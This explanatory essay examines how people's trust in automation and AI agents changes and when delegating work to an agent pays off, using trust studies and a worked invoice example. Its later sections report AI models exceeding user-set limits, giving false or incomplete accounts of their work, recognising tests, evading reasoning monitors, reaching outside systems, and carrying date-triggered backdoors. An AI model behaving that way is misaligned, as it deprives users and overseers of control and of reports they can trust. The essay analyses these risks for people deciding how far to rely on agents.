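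She can also test the update by giving the old and new versions the same tasks. If the new version succeeds on all of 299 tasks drawn at random from those the old version handles dependably, then by the calculation above she can be 95% confident that the update has broken fewer than about 1% of such tasks. This usually takes less work than building a new record, and she can see from any failures where the old record no longer applies.

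## How people's trust follows changes in competence

Most customers would adjust their trust in a carpenter from job to job without calculating his success rate. To study this process, psychologists have people work with a machine that sometimes fails, and repeatedly ask how much they trust it. Many also record whether people use the machine or take its advice, because trust and reliance can change independently. Neither measure shows how much people should have trusted the machine.

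### Faults in a simulated plant

In *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992), Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could control two pumps and a heater by hand or leave them on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days, including ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes how trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after faults on trials 26 and 40. Lee and Moray found that trust then recovered over several trials.

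One fault lasted a single trial and the other continued for a whole day, according to Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*. They give Lee and Moray's equation for trust on trial t as

$$T_t = \phi_1 T_{t-1} + A_1(P_t + \phi_2 P_{t-1}) + A_2(F_t + \phi_3 F_{t-1}) + a_t$$

where T is trust, P is the plant's performance, F marks a fault, a is random variation, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to the data. A fault can therefore reduce trust twice, once directly and once by spoiling the output.

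The first term makes trust slow to change. Suppose φ₁ is 0.6 and a fault immediately lowers trust by 3 points, and ignore the other effects. If the fault lasts one trial, trust is still 1.8 points below normal one trial later and 0.4 below four trials later. If the fault continues, the loss grows from 3 points to 4.8, then 5.9, and approaches 7.5. So trust keeps falling for a while even though the pump is no worse than on the first faulty trial.

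Yang and her colleagues ran an experiment in which 75 people had to say which of two pictures they had seen before. On each of 40 trials, participants chose a picture, received a computer's recommendation, chose again, and learned whether their final answer was right. The computer was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Its failures changed people's trust more than its successes did.

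This asymmetry is not necessarily a bias. Someone who has seen 17 successes and one failure would estimate a success rate of 0.90 by the simple counting rule. Another success would raise the estimate by half a percentage point, while a failure would lower it by more than four. When a machine is usually right, a failure is more surprising than a success and should change people's minds more.

A clearer sign of bias is that trust fell further after bad advice if the person's final answer was also wrong. If the computer wrongly recommends the left-hand picture to two people and only one takes the advice, that person will tend to lose more trust in it, even though the computer made the same mistake both times. Yang and colleagues also found that good advice raised trust more when people had first answered wrongly themselves. They treat this as a bias too, but it may be partly reasonable, since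 a correct answer to a question the person found hard is better evidence of skill.

### When reliability changes gradually

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Human Factors, 2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people judge which colour was dominant in an image, with automated advice, over 300 trials. For one group the advice got worse, from 100% correct to 50%, which is no better than chance. For another it improved from 50% to 100%. Trust fell in both groups. In a further experiment the advice improved from 70% to 100%, and trust rose. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using automation only once it is reliable enough, because trust is hard to recover after a bad start.

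Two follow-ups from the same laboratory complicate this. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked people to answer before and after seeing the computer's advice, to count how often those who disagreed with it switched their answer to match. They analysed 80 of the 139 people they recruited, after excluding those who did little better than chance unaided. Reported trust stayed flat whether the advice improved or got worse, but switching rose slightly in the group whose advice improved and fell slightly in the other. These trends were 2 or 3 percentage points per block of 50 trials. Neither was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

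Participants in that study never learned which answers were correct, and they could hardly have judged the advice themselves because the images were 51% one colour and 49% the other. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, gave another 80 people the right answer after every trial. Trust still didn't follow reliability. The group that began with perfect advice trusted it more throughout, and the gap did not appear to narrow. By the end, people whose advice had become no better than chance probably trusted it more than the others trusted advice that had become perfect. First impressions seem to have affected trust more than the 250 later trials did.

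People track changes in reliability better when researchers ask them to estimate it instead of rating their trust. In *The Perception of Automation Reliability and Acceptance of Automated Advice*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) found that people's estimates started too low. When the automation's reliability changed, the estimates moved towards the new figure but didn't reach it. They also dipped just after the automation gave wrong advice.

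Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, tested how people make such estimates. In one experiment, participants classified ships with automated advice that was right 90% or 60% of the time for the first 40 decisions, then 75% for the next 80, without being told about the change. In the best-fitting model, people move their estimate part of the way towards each new result, by an amount that depends on how changeable the automation seems. This resembles the forgetting factor used in reputation systems, although people varied a good deal in how they learned.

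A rating of trust therefore seems to include more than an estimate of reliability, and reliance depends on still other factors. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that people who trusted automation more were not necessarily more likely to depend on it.

### Bayesians, disbelievers and oscillators

An average can hide people whose trust changes in quite different ways. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, had 130 people search drone photographs for threats while also keeping a moving circle on target. A detector that was right between 62% and 70% of the time gave a warning or an all-clear on each of 100 trials. Participants rated their trust after every trial, and the researchers fitted each person's ratings with a weighted version of the formula for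 rating traders on eBay:

$$\hat{t} = \frac{\alpha_0 + n_s w_s}{\alpha_0 + n_s w_s + \beta_0 + n_f w_f}$$

Here n_s and n_f are the numbers of successes and failures so far, w_s and w_f are the weights the person gives them, and α₀ and β₀ are the person's starting beliefs.

Chung and Yang then sorted people by their average trust and by how well the formula predicted it. They classed 91 as Bayesian decision makers, 25 as disbelievers, whose trust was very low throughout, and 14 as oscillators, whose trust swung unpredictably. Others have found simpler divisions, such as between confident and sceptical users of automated cars.

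The label "Bayesian" doesn't mean that these people's trust was accurate, and the formula fitted the disbelievers almost as well. The disbelievers started with low trust and, on average, gave a failure 15 times as much weight as a success. The Bayesians weighted the two about equally, but their starting beliefs were so strong that experience could barely change them. With the Bayesians' average values, 66 successes and 34 failures would raise trust only from 0.64 to 0.66.

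The disbelievers followed the detector without checking on 18% of trials, compared with 42% for the Bayesians. The extra checking did not significantly improve their threat detection and it hurt their tracking, so they scored 963 points overall against the Bayesians' 1,082. A single trust rating was a poor guide to using this detector. In the version that was right 62% of the time, only 8 of the 44 warnings were real, while 54 of the 56 all-clears were correct, so an operator would have done well to believe the all-clears and check the warnings.

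Chung and Yang could predict a person's type from traits such as neuroticism and expectations of automation with 70% accuracy. Guessing "Bayesian" every time would be about as accurate, because 70% of the participants were Bayesians. Unlike such guessing, their method did identify some of the other types.

### The emergency robot

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) found that people followed a robot in a simulated emergency even after it had guided them badly. The robot first led each of 26 people to a meeting room, taking half of them by a roundabout route. While they were in the room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and a fire alarm went off. When participants came out, the robot was pointing them towards an exit they had not used before. All 26 followed it, although they could have left the way they had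 come in.

The researchers then tested worse robot failures with a few more participants. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most of them did not leave by the familiar route.

The result surprised Robinette and his colleagues, because in their earlier computer simulations people had tended not to trust a robot after it made mistakes. People in smoke have little time to think, and may assume that a robot labelled as an emergency guide knows something they don't. Some may also have suspected that the fire wasn't real. So the experiment is better evidence about reliance than about trust. It shows that people may still follow a robot after seeing it fail, which would have been a serious mistake in a real fire.

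### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

Devitt writes that a single failure of integrity can destroy trust in a way that a single failure of competence does not. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues provide some of the best-known evidence in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004). Participants assessed a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in a previous accounting job, either because she didn't know the tax rules well enough or because she broke them on purpose. She then either apologised or denied responsibility. Apologising repaired trust better when the accusation concerned competence, while denial worked better when it concerned integrity.

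This experiment was designed to compare ways of repairing trust, not to measure which accusation does more damage, so it supports Devitt's claim only indirectly. The explanation for its result is more helpful. People expect a competent accountant to make occasional mistakes, but they don't expect an honest one to commit occasional fraud. An apology for fraud therefore confirms that she is dishonest, while an apology for a mistake may show that she has learned.

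That reasoning is often sound. Suppose competent accountants make a serious error in 1 return out of 20 and incompetent ones in 1 out of 4. An error then multiplies the odds that an accountant is incompetent by 5. If honest accountants falsify 1 return in 10,000 and dishonest ones 1 in 100, a false return multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 100. A failure is more revealing when a good agent would rarely fail in that way, and some failures of competence are as revealing as dishonesty. If a pilot can't find the landing gear lever even once, passengers know that something is badly wrong.

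Devitt makes an exception for AI. She says that people may stop trusting an image-recognition program after it mistakes wavy lines for a starfish once, however well it did before. She also cites the first fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which caused much more doubt than the many fatal crashes caused by human drivers. But in a later paper on farm robots, Devitt suggests that a farmer whose fruit-picking robot gets stuck on a muddy path may be annoyed but will probably clear the path next time and keep using the robot. The farmer is more likely to lose trust if the robot picks fruit in a way she can't understand, or if its maker charges her for access to her own data.

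The experiments mostly support the later paper. Lee and Moray's operators regained their trust after a fault. In *The more you know*, Kraus (2019) found that drivers' trust in automated driving fell after a malfunction and recovered during the same drive, but didn't fall at all when they got more information about the system. The starfish and Tesla cases are examples of public doubt, but Devitt gives no measurements of trust before and after them.

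Her two accounts may be compatible if people judge an error by what it seems to reveal about a machine's competence. A farmer can see why a robot got stuck and knows how to prevent it. The starfish error is baffling, and people may wonder whether the program can recognise anything. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, report that trust falls quickly when algorithms make mistakes, especially on tasks that people consider easy. Losing trust over an easy task is sensible when judging a person, who would rarely fail at something easy and succeed at something much harder. It is riskier with a machine, because the tasks that are easy for it may be different.

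It can also be unclear whether an AI's failure shows a lack of skill or a lack of honesty. Everett and colleagues mention that chatbots have a reputation for "lying" because they produce false statements. A user who finds an invented reference might conclude that the chatbot is bad at citations or that it is dishonest. On Devitt's account, the second conclusion would harm the user's trust more.

### Aversion to algorithms and preference for them

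Devitt's broader suggestion, that people forgive machines less readily than they forgive other people, has better support. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts before betting on either the model or a human forecaster. Those who had watched the model, and so had seen it make errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Because the model was the better bet, this was a costly mistake.

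Logg, Minson and Moore seem to find the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made numerical estimates, such as someone's weight from a photograph, and then received advice. They relied more on the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from people. Experienced forecasters were an exception, and ignoring good advice made them less accurate.

The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, while the aversion in Dietvorst's experiments appeared after people had. Many people may expect an algorithm to be nearly perfect, so an ordinary rate of error disappoints them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a later paper by Dietvorst and his colleagues, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The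 farmer who clears the robot's path has similar control.

### Whether trust peaks at human-level competence

Devitt proposes a curve on which trust falls once a machine becomes more competent than people. She bases this mainly on move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled him. Go players normally make sense of an opponent by learning about their teacher, experience and preferred style, and Devitt points out that none of this was available for AlphaGo. She asks readers to imagine a machine that commands a platoon and sends soldiers somewhere for reasons they can't follow. In her view, developers must show that trust can survive this.

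The AlphaGo match doesn't test the curve, since Lee was trying to beat the program and had no reason to rely on it. A proper test would raise a machine's competence past the human level and measure trust below and above that level. The usual finding that better performance brings more trust is not enough either. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) quotes a correlation of 0.60 between robot performance and trust from a 2021 meta-analysis, but most robots are worse than people at most tasks, so the studies behind it could all lie on the rising part of the curve.

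Devitt's argument also depends on the machine becoming harder to understand as it improves, but researchers can vary understandability and performance separately. Dekarske and colleagues paired people with a computer partner in a search for hidden circles. The partner swept the grid in rows, moved at random or went straight to each target, which looked almost the same as moving at random. Separately, the researchers varied how many of its finds the partner reported. In an earlier analysis, trust was higher when the partner was more capable and when its strategy was easier to follow. If that holds generally, trust in a machine that improves beyond the human level would fall only when the loss of understanding outweighed the gain in performance.

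The behaviour of Go players after 2016 is the closest thing to a real-world test. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used a Go program to score 5.8 million moves that professionals had played since 1950. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo, and players made more moves that nobody had tried before. Moves that resemble the program's own tend to score highly, so the higher scores may not show that players really improved, but they do suggest that professionals adopted the machines' ideas.

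This is evidence against the falling half of the curve, at least for experts who can take their time studying a strange move and see whether it wins games. Soldiers who receive a strange order can do neither, so Devitt could still be right about them.

Surveys of AI users show trust and use moving in opposite directions. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Two-thirds used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries with earlier figures, trust in AI had fallen since 2022, while AI systems had become far more capable. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, but only 33% trusted their accuracy and 46% distrusted it.

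The developers' complaints suggest that this is not the far side of Devitt's curve. Their most common frustration was with answers that were almost right, which is a complaint about ordinary mistakes rather than brilliance they couldn't follow. Greater use also gives people more chances to see errors, as Dietvorst's participants did.

People can also misjudge tools they have used themselves. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools from early that year, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The result is weak evidence about today's tools, but the programmers' error shows that users' impressions can be unreliable.

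Records of behaviour give a more detailed picture of trust than surveys. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of the company's programming agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. A survey asking only whether they trusted the agent more or less would not have shown this change.

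## Deciding when to rely on an artificial agent

A user who lets a programming agent work without approving each step is making a bet. She may make it because she trusts the agent, but whether it is a good bet depends on the agent's chance of success and on what she stands to gain or lose.

### The threshold rule

In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman analysed trust as a bet of this kind. One of his examples is a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned the London bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon because an Amsterdam shipyard wouldn't release his ship without £200,000 in cash. A manager at the bank arranged the payment within minutes, with nothing signed. He was risking the bank's money to gain the interest and the shipowner's future business.

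Let p be the chance that the other party performs. G is how much better off the truster will be if that happens than if she had not relied on them, and L is how much worse off she will be if they fail. Relying pays on average when

$$pG - (1-p)L > 0$$

and collecting the terms in p gives

$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

Coleman writes the same condition as odds, p/(1 − p) > L/G. The rule is best known from the chapter on trust in his *Foundations of social theory* (1990). If Hambros stood to gain £2,000 (an invented figure), the manager needed to be just over 99% sure of getting the money back. The rule assumes that the truster neither dislikes nor enjoys risk, so a small bank that one bad loan could ruin should demand better odds.

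Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) object to defining trust as the choice of a risky option, because recent research suggests that trust and risk-taking are different things. That seems right, but the rule can still guide reliance, because the shipowner could be a good bet even for a manager who had no feelings about him either way.

G and L both depend on what the truster would otherwise do. If a success is worth S, a failure F and her next-best option N, then G is S − N, L is N − F, and the threshold is (N − F)/(S − F). If her next-best option is a person who succeeds with probability q at the same cost, the threshold is q, so the machine only has to succeed more often than the person. If the person costs c more than the machine, the threshold falls to q − c/(S − F).

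### Devitt's surgeon, clerk and picking robot

Devitt suggests that on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 1 (absolute trust), we may need to trust a surgeon 0.99 to agree to brain surgery, but a checkout clerk only 0.65 to finish our shopping. She offers these numbers as illustrations. If we read them as probabilities of success, then under the rule the surgeon's threshold implies a loss 99 times the gain (0.99/0.01), and the clerk's implies a loss about 1.9 times the gain (0.65/0.35).

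The 0.99 threshold for a surgeon doesn't suit every brain operation. Suppose a tumour will kill a patient in six months, a successful operation would give her 20 years beyond that, and a failed one would kill her at once. If she cares only about how long she lives, she should accept any chance of success above 0.5/20.5, or about 2.4%. A threshold of 0.99 makes more sense for an operation she could safely do without. It also makes sense if she could choose another surgeon with a 99% success rate, and Devitt describes the decision as a choice of neurosurgeon.

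Devitt also imagines a robot that picks capsicums and drops one in ten. If each successful pick earns the farmer 50 cents and each drop costs her 50 cents, her threshold is 0.5. A robot with a success rate of 0.9 is then well worth using, and she makes $400 on every 1,000 capsicums. If someone adapted the same algorithms to lift children from a boat, Devitt says, dropping one in ten would be "absolutely unacceptable".

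Sending the robot would certainly be unacceptable if human rescuers were available who dropped one child in 1,000, because the threshold would then be 0.999. But if nobody else could reach a sinking boat, sending the robot would be better than letting all the children drown. The figure of 0.9 comes from picking capsicums, and nobody knows how often the robot would drop a frightened child in a rough sea.

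### Checking the work

James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objects that Coleman's rule leaves out the alternatives to trusting, such as insurance and monitoring. In James's own model, an employer either leaves a worker unsupervised or pays to monitor him. Monitoring makes the worker more likely to be honest, since he could lose his wages. The prospect of a check won't make an AI agent read an invoice more accurately, so checking helps with mistakes of this kind only by catching them.

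Suppose a check costs c and catches a share d of failures early enough for the user to do the job another way. Relying on the agent and checking its work then pays when

$$pG > (1-p)(1-d)L + c$$

and checking is better than not checking when (1 − p)dL > c. In other words, a check is worth paying for if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost.

### A week's invoices

Suppose a company's bookkeeper spends eight hours a week matching 600 supplier invoices to orders, querying any that don't match and paying the rest. An AI agent could do this instead. Assume that the company saves $400 if the agent does the whole job properly and loses $3,600 if it botches the job and nobody notices. Assume also that a two-hour check by the bookkeeper costs $100 and catches 90% of botched jobs, which she then redoes.

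Checking the agent's results lowers the success rate it needs from 0.9 to about 0.61. The manager should leave the job to the bookkeeper if the agent's rate is below about 0.61, delegate it and check the results if the rate is between that and about 0.969, and delegate it without checks if the rate is higher, because the checks would then cost more than they save. To estimate the agent's success rate, she can start with its skill.

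Benchmarks give her a rough idea. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports a gain of 6.2 points on an internal OpenAI test based on practical work in fields such as finance. These are the developer's own figures, and even if accurate, they don't show how likely the agent is to get this company's invoices right.

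The manager would learn more by giving the agent invoices from several past weeks, for which the bookkeeper already has the answers. If the agent always matches invoices correctly but writes muddled queries to suppliers, the manager can delegate the matching and leave the queries to the bookkeeper. Agents also succeed less often on longer tasks, as METR's time horizons show, so it may help to split the job into parts and check each one before the next begins.

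The manager may have a record of the agent's work, but it could be out of date. Suppose the agent did the job well in 19 of the last 20 weeks. By the simple counting rule, its chance of success next week is 0.91. Then the developer replaces the underlying model. If the manager gives the old record a fifth of its weight, the estimate drops to 0.8. Without checks, this turns an average saving of $36 a week into a loss of $400 a week. With checks, the average saving falls from $231 to $148 a week, so the agent is still worth using after the update, but only with checks.

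It would take 33 good weeks in a row to raise the estimate from 0.8 to 0.969, and the developer may well have replaced the model again by then. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor in November. A model can also change without getting a new name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a safety report on an October update to two models that kept their names. The manager can avoid the wait by testing each new version on 33 weeks of old invoices, which might take a day, less time than she would need to test a new bookkeeper.

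An estimate of 0.8 could describe an erratic agent that might fail on any week's invoices, or a steady one that fails only in the one week in five with foreign-currency invoices. The manager can tell these apart by running the agent on the same week's invoices several times, as researchers do to measure pass^k. If foreign-currency invoices are the problem, she should send them to the bookkeeper and let the agent handle the rest.

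If the agent is erratic, she can run it twice and have the bookkeeper check every invoice on which the two runs disagree. Suppose each run gets 12 of the week's 600 invoices wrong. If the errors are independent, both runs will be wrong about the same invoice only about once a month. But if half of the errors come from a confusing layout that misleads the agent every time, six wrong invoices a week will get through, because both runs will make the same mistakes and the bookkeeper won't be asked to check them.

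An agent with the skill and a good recent record can still work badly on a particular morning because of a fault in the developer's service or a broken connection to the company's files. The manager could first test it on 20 invoices with known answers. Suppose there is a fault on 2% of mornings, and the agent fails the test 70% of the time when there is a fault and 2% of the time when there isn't. One failure raises the chance of a fault to about 42%, and a second raises it to about 96%. She should then wait for the developer to fix the service rather than look for a different agent. Given Laban's results, she should also start a new conversation and put all the instructions in one message.

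The cost of a failure depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. Suppose the bank holds the agent's payments for three days, long enough for most mistakes to come to light, which reduces the loss from a botched job to $600. The threshold without checks drops from 0.9 to 0.6. At a success rate of 0.8, the agent now saves $200 a week without checks, more than it saved with checks when it could pay suppliers immediately. The delay helps even though the agent is no better at the job. Holding payments won't help if the agent emails a confidential file to the wrong supplier, so the manager might reasonably let it draft emails but not send them.

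### Recent flights and staged permissions

Aviation authorities already assume that competence fades. In the United States, a private pilot's certificate doesn't expire, but to carry passengers the pilot must have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days in the same kind of aircraft, and must have made them at night to carry passengers at night. She also needs a review with an instructor every two years. Other rules concern her condition, such as a ban on flying within eight hours of drinking alcohol. The authorities therefore check skill, recent experience and condition separately, much as the manager did with the agent.

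A pilot who has gone more than 90 days without a landing can still fly alone, which is one way to regain her right to carry passengers. Under the threshold rule, a lower chance of a safe flight is acceptable when she is alone because a crash would put fewer people at risk. The 90-day limit is somewhat arbitrary, since skill doesn't suddenly disappear on the ninety-first day, and an airline veteran's skill probably fades more slowly than a beginner's. But the limit is easy to check, and the pilot doesn't have to judge whether she is still good enough.

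Copying the pilots' 90-day limit for AI agents would be a mistake, because a language model doesn't lose skill through disuse, although its knowledge may go out of date. Updating a model is like moving a pilot to a different kind of aircraft, in which she must make new landings however recently she flew the old one.

Developers have mostly limited what agents may do rather than how long they may do it. The command-line version of OpenAI's programming agent Codex, released in April 2025, let users choose between three settings. In the most cautious, the agent could read files but had to ask before changing them or running commands. In the next, it could also edit files without asking. In the least restrictive, it could run commands without asking too, but only inside one folder and without network access. These limits reduce the possible loss, as requiring student pilots to fly without passengers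 does.

The limits on a pilot return automatically if she stops flying, but a user who chooses an agent's freest setting usually keeps it until she changes it. Anthropic's figures suggest that people give agents more freedom as they get used to them. They grant some of that freedom because of experience with models the developer has since replaced. A rule closer to the pilots' would return the agent to the most cautious setting after every update, until it passed the user's own tests.

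Some newer restrictions depend on who is using the model. OpenAI set GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk. This restriction reflects a judgement about the user's intentions, so it doesn't help an honest user decide how much to delegate.

OpenAI also restricted its own use of its most capable models in 2026, after test versions reached outside systems over the internet. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company paused training and resumed it only after cutting off the models' internet access. This restriction let training continue with less risk to outside systems.

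### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was intended to do complex work in ChatGPT and Codex with less human help. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that in the company's tests the model had got better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

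Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in some tests the model carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when doing so was unsafe, or gave a false account of what it had done. The incident that led OpenAI to pause training that month involved a different model.

In Devitt's terms, the false accounts were failures of honesty, so they belong under integrity. The model's habit of exceeding its limits is harder to classify, because it may have misunderstood the limits or ignored them. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and getting it to work through obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. An agent that gives up when it can't open a file will fail more often than one that looks for another way to open it, but it is also less likely to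 open something it shouldn't.

False reports would change the manager's decision about the invoices even if the agent did the work a little better. If the agent reports that it matched all 600 invoices but doesn't mention 30 that it couldn't open, the bookkeeper is less likely to find the problem. Suppose the agent's success rate rises from 0.8 to 0.85, but her check catches only half of the botched jobs instead of 90%. The agent would then cost the company $30 a week instead of saving it $148. Even with checks, it would need a success rate of 0.86 to be worth using, up from 0.61. So the machine's own honesty matters more than Devitt suggests, at least to anyone who relies on its reports of its own work.

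OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One version later, the company was holding back a model partly because it was worse at this.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (roughly, whether it does what people intend) but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The blogger thezvi quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and thinks the similar scores are a bad sign, because he predicts that tests will become more misleading as models improve. The finding about obstacles is enough reason by itself for the manager to check which files the new version opened before she believes its summary.

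### A machine that passes every test until a set date

All of these calculations depend on the assumption that past results are a guide to future ones. Devitt challenges this assumption with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined an object as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain time t, or if it is blue and not examined before t. Before t, every emerald examined is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second statement implies that emeralds first examined after t will be blue.

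Devitt's counterpart is a robot with a hidden objective set for 2025, which until then passes every test an honest robot would. Suppose one robot in 1,000 is like this. Both kinds are equally likely to succeed at each test before the date, so the odds that a robot has the hidden objective stay at 1 to 999 however many successes it records. After 100,000 successes and no failures, the counting rule would put the chance of another success at 0.99999, but for a job after the date the chance can't be higher than 0.999. If a betrayal would do 10,000 times as much harm as a success does good, relying on the robot is justified only when the chance of success is above about 0.9999, so no number of tests before the date would justify relying on it for a later job.

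Goodman's own solution was to prefer "green" to "grue" because "green" has a long history of use in successful predictions and "grue" has none. This offers little reassurance about robots, because any programmer can write software that changes a robot's behavior on a set date, whereas we know of nothing that would make emeralds found after a certain date blue.

For the same reason, though, the robot is easier to investigate than the emeralds. Devitt says that there was no way to know from experience that it would switch, but a tester could set its clock forward to 2026 and watch what it did. That would expose a simple trigger, but not one that checked the date against an outside source or waited for a signal from the robot's makers. Devitt points out that someone could activate or change such a program remotely. In 2024, researchers led by Anthropic showed that something similar is possible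 with language models. They trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

A model could also behave differently in tests without any malicious programmer. The GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by thezvi, reports more signs that the model recognises when it is being tested than GPT-6 Astra showed. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but if it does behave better when it recognises a test, a longer record of passed tests won't reveal how it behaves the rest of the time. One remedy is to have another program check the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. But according to the same card, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

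### Relying on regulators, makers and operating teams

Devitt proposes relying on a complex machine's regulators, makers and operating teams instead of judging the machine directly. She also lists suitable environmental conditions, although these are a requirement for success rather than a source of testimony. Her proposal adapts David Hume's view that we should believe a speaker only if we have observed that he usually tells the truth. A passenger who can't assess an autonomous aircraft can still know that its regulator and manufacturer have been right about earlier aircraft, and infer that they are probably right about this one.

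Coleman distinguishes two kinds of intermediary, advisers and guarantors. An adviser who recommends the wrong person loses only some of his reputation for good judgement, while a guarantor loses money. Hambros was a guarantor, because it owed the Amsterdam bank £200,000 whether or not the shipowner paid. A regulator that approves an AI system is usually an adviser, but a developer that agrees to pay for the damage its agent does is a guarantor. In the invoice example, a guarantee that covered 80% of a $3,600 loss would lower the threshold for relying on the agent without checks from 0.9 to 0.64. It would also give the developer a reason to find faults before its customers did. In the boat example, however, money could not make up for the robot dropping the children.

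Devitt recognises that her proposal has trouble with new technology. A company's history concerns its earlier products, and even a good team can build something so new that the company's history is little help in judging whether it is safe. In such cases she recommends adding inference to the best explanation, asking what would best account for everything we know about the system. She also suggests that each person or organisation draw up its own weighted list of factors and set a threshold for trust. She doesn't say what the weights should be, so two careful buyers could follow her advice and reach opposite conclusions.

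The institutions may also depend on one another. Suppose the maker, the regulator and the operating team would each miss a hidden fault one time in ten. If they investigate separately, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. If the regulator and the operators rely on the maker's test results, all three will miss it about one time in ten. In the case of Devitt's malicious programmers, the maker hides the fault.

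People's confidence in institutions can change for reasons unrelated to a particular machine. Coleman cites surveys that asked Americans how much confidence they had in the people running nine kinds of institution, including medicine, the military and major companies. Between about 1966 and 1976, the share expressing a great deal of confidence fell for seven of the nine. If people trusted a machine because they trusted such institutions, they could lose that trust while the machine worked as well as ever, or keep it after the machine had become dangerous.

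OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence for Devitt's proposal, since the company found problems that most customers would have struggled to find, and gave up a planned release because of them. But OpenAI also ran the tests, decided what counted as passing and chose how much to publish. Customers who want more than the company's word need someone outside it who can repeat the tests on the version they will use.
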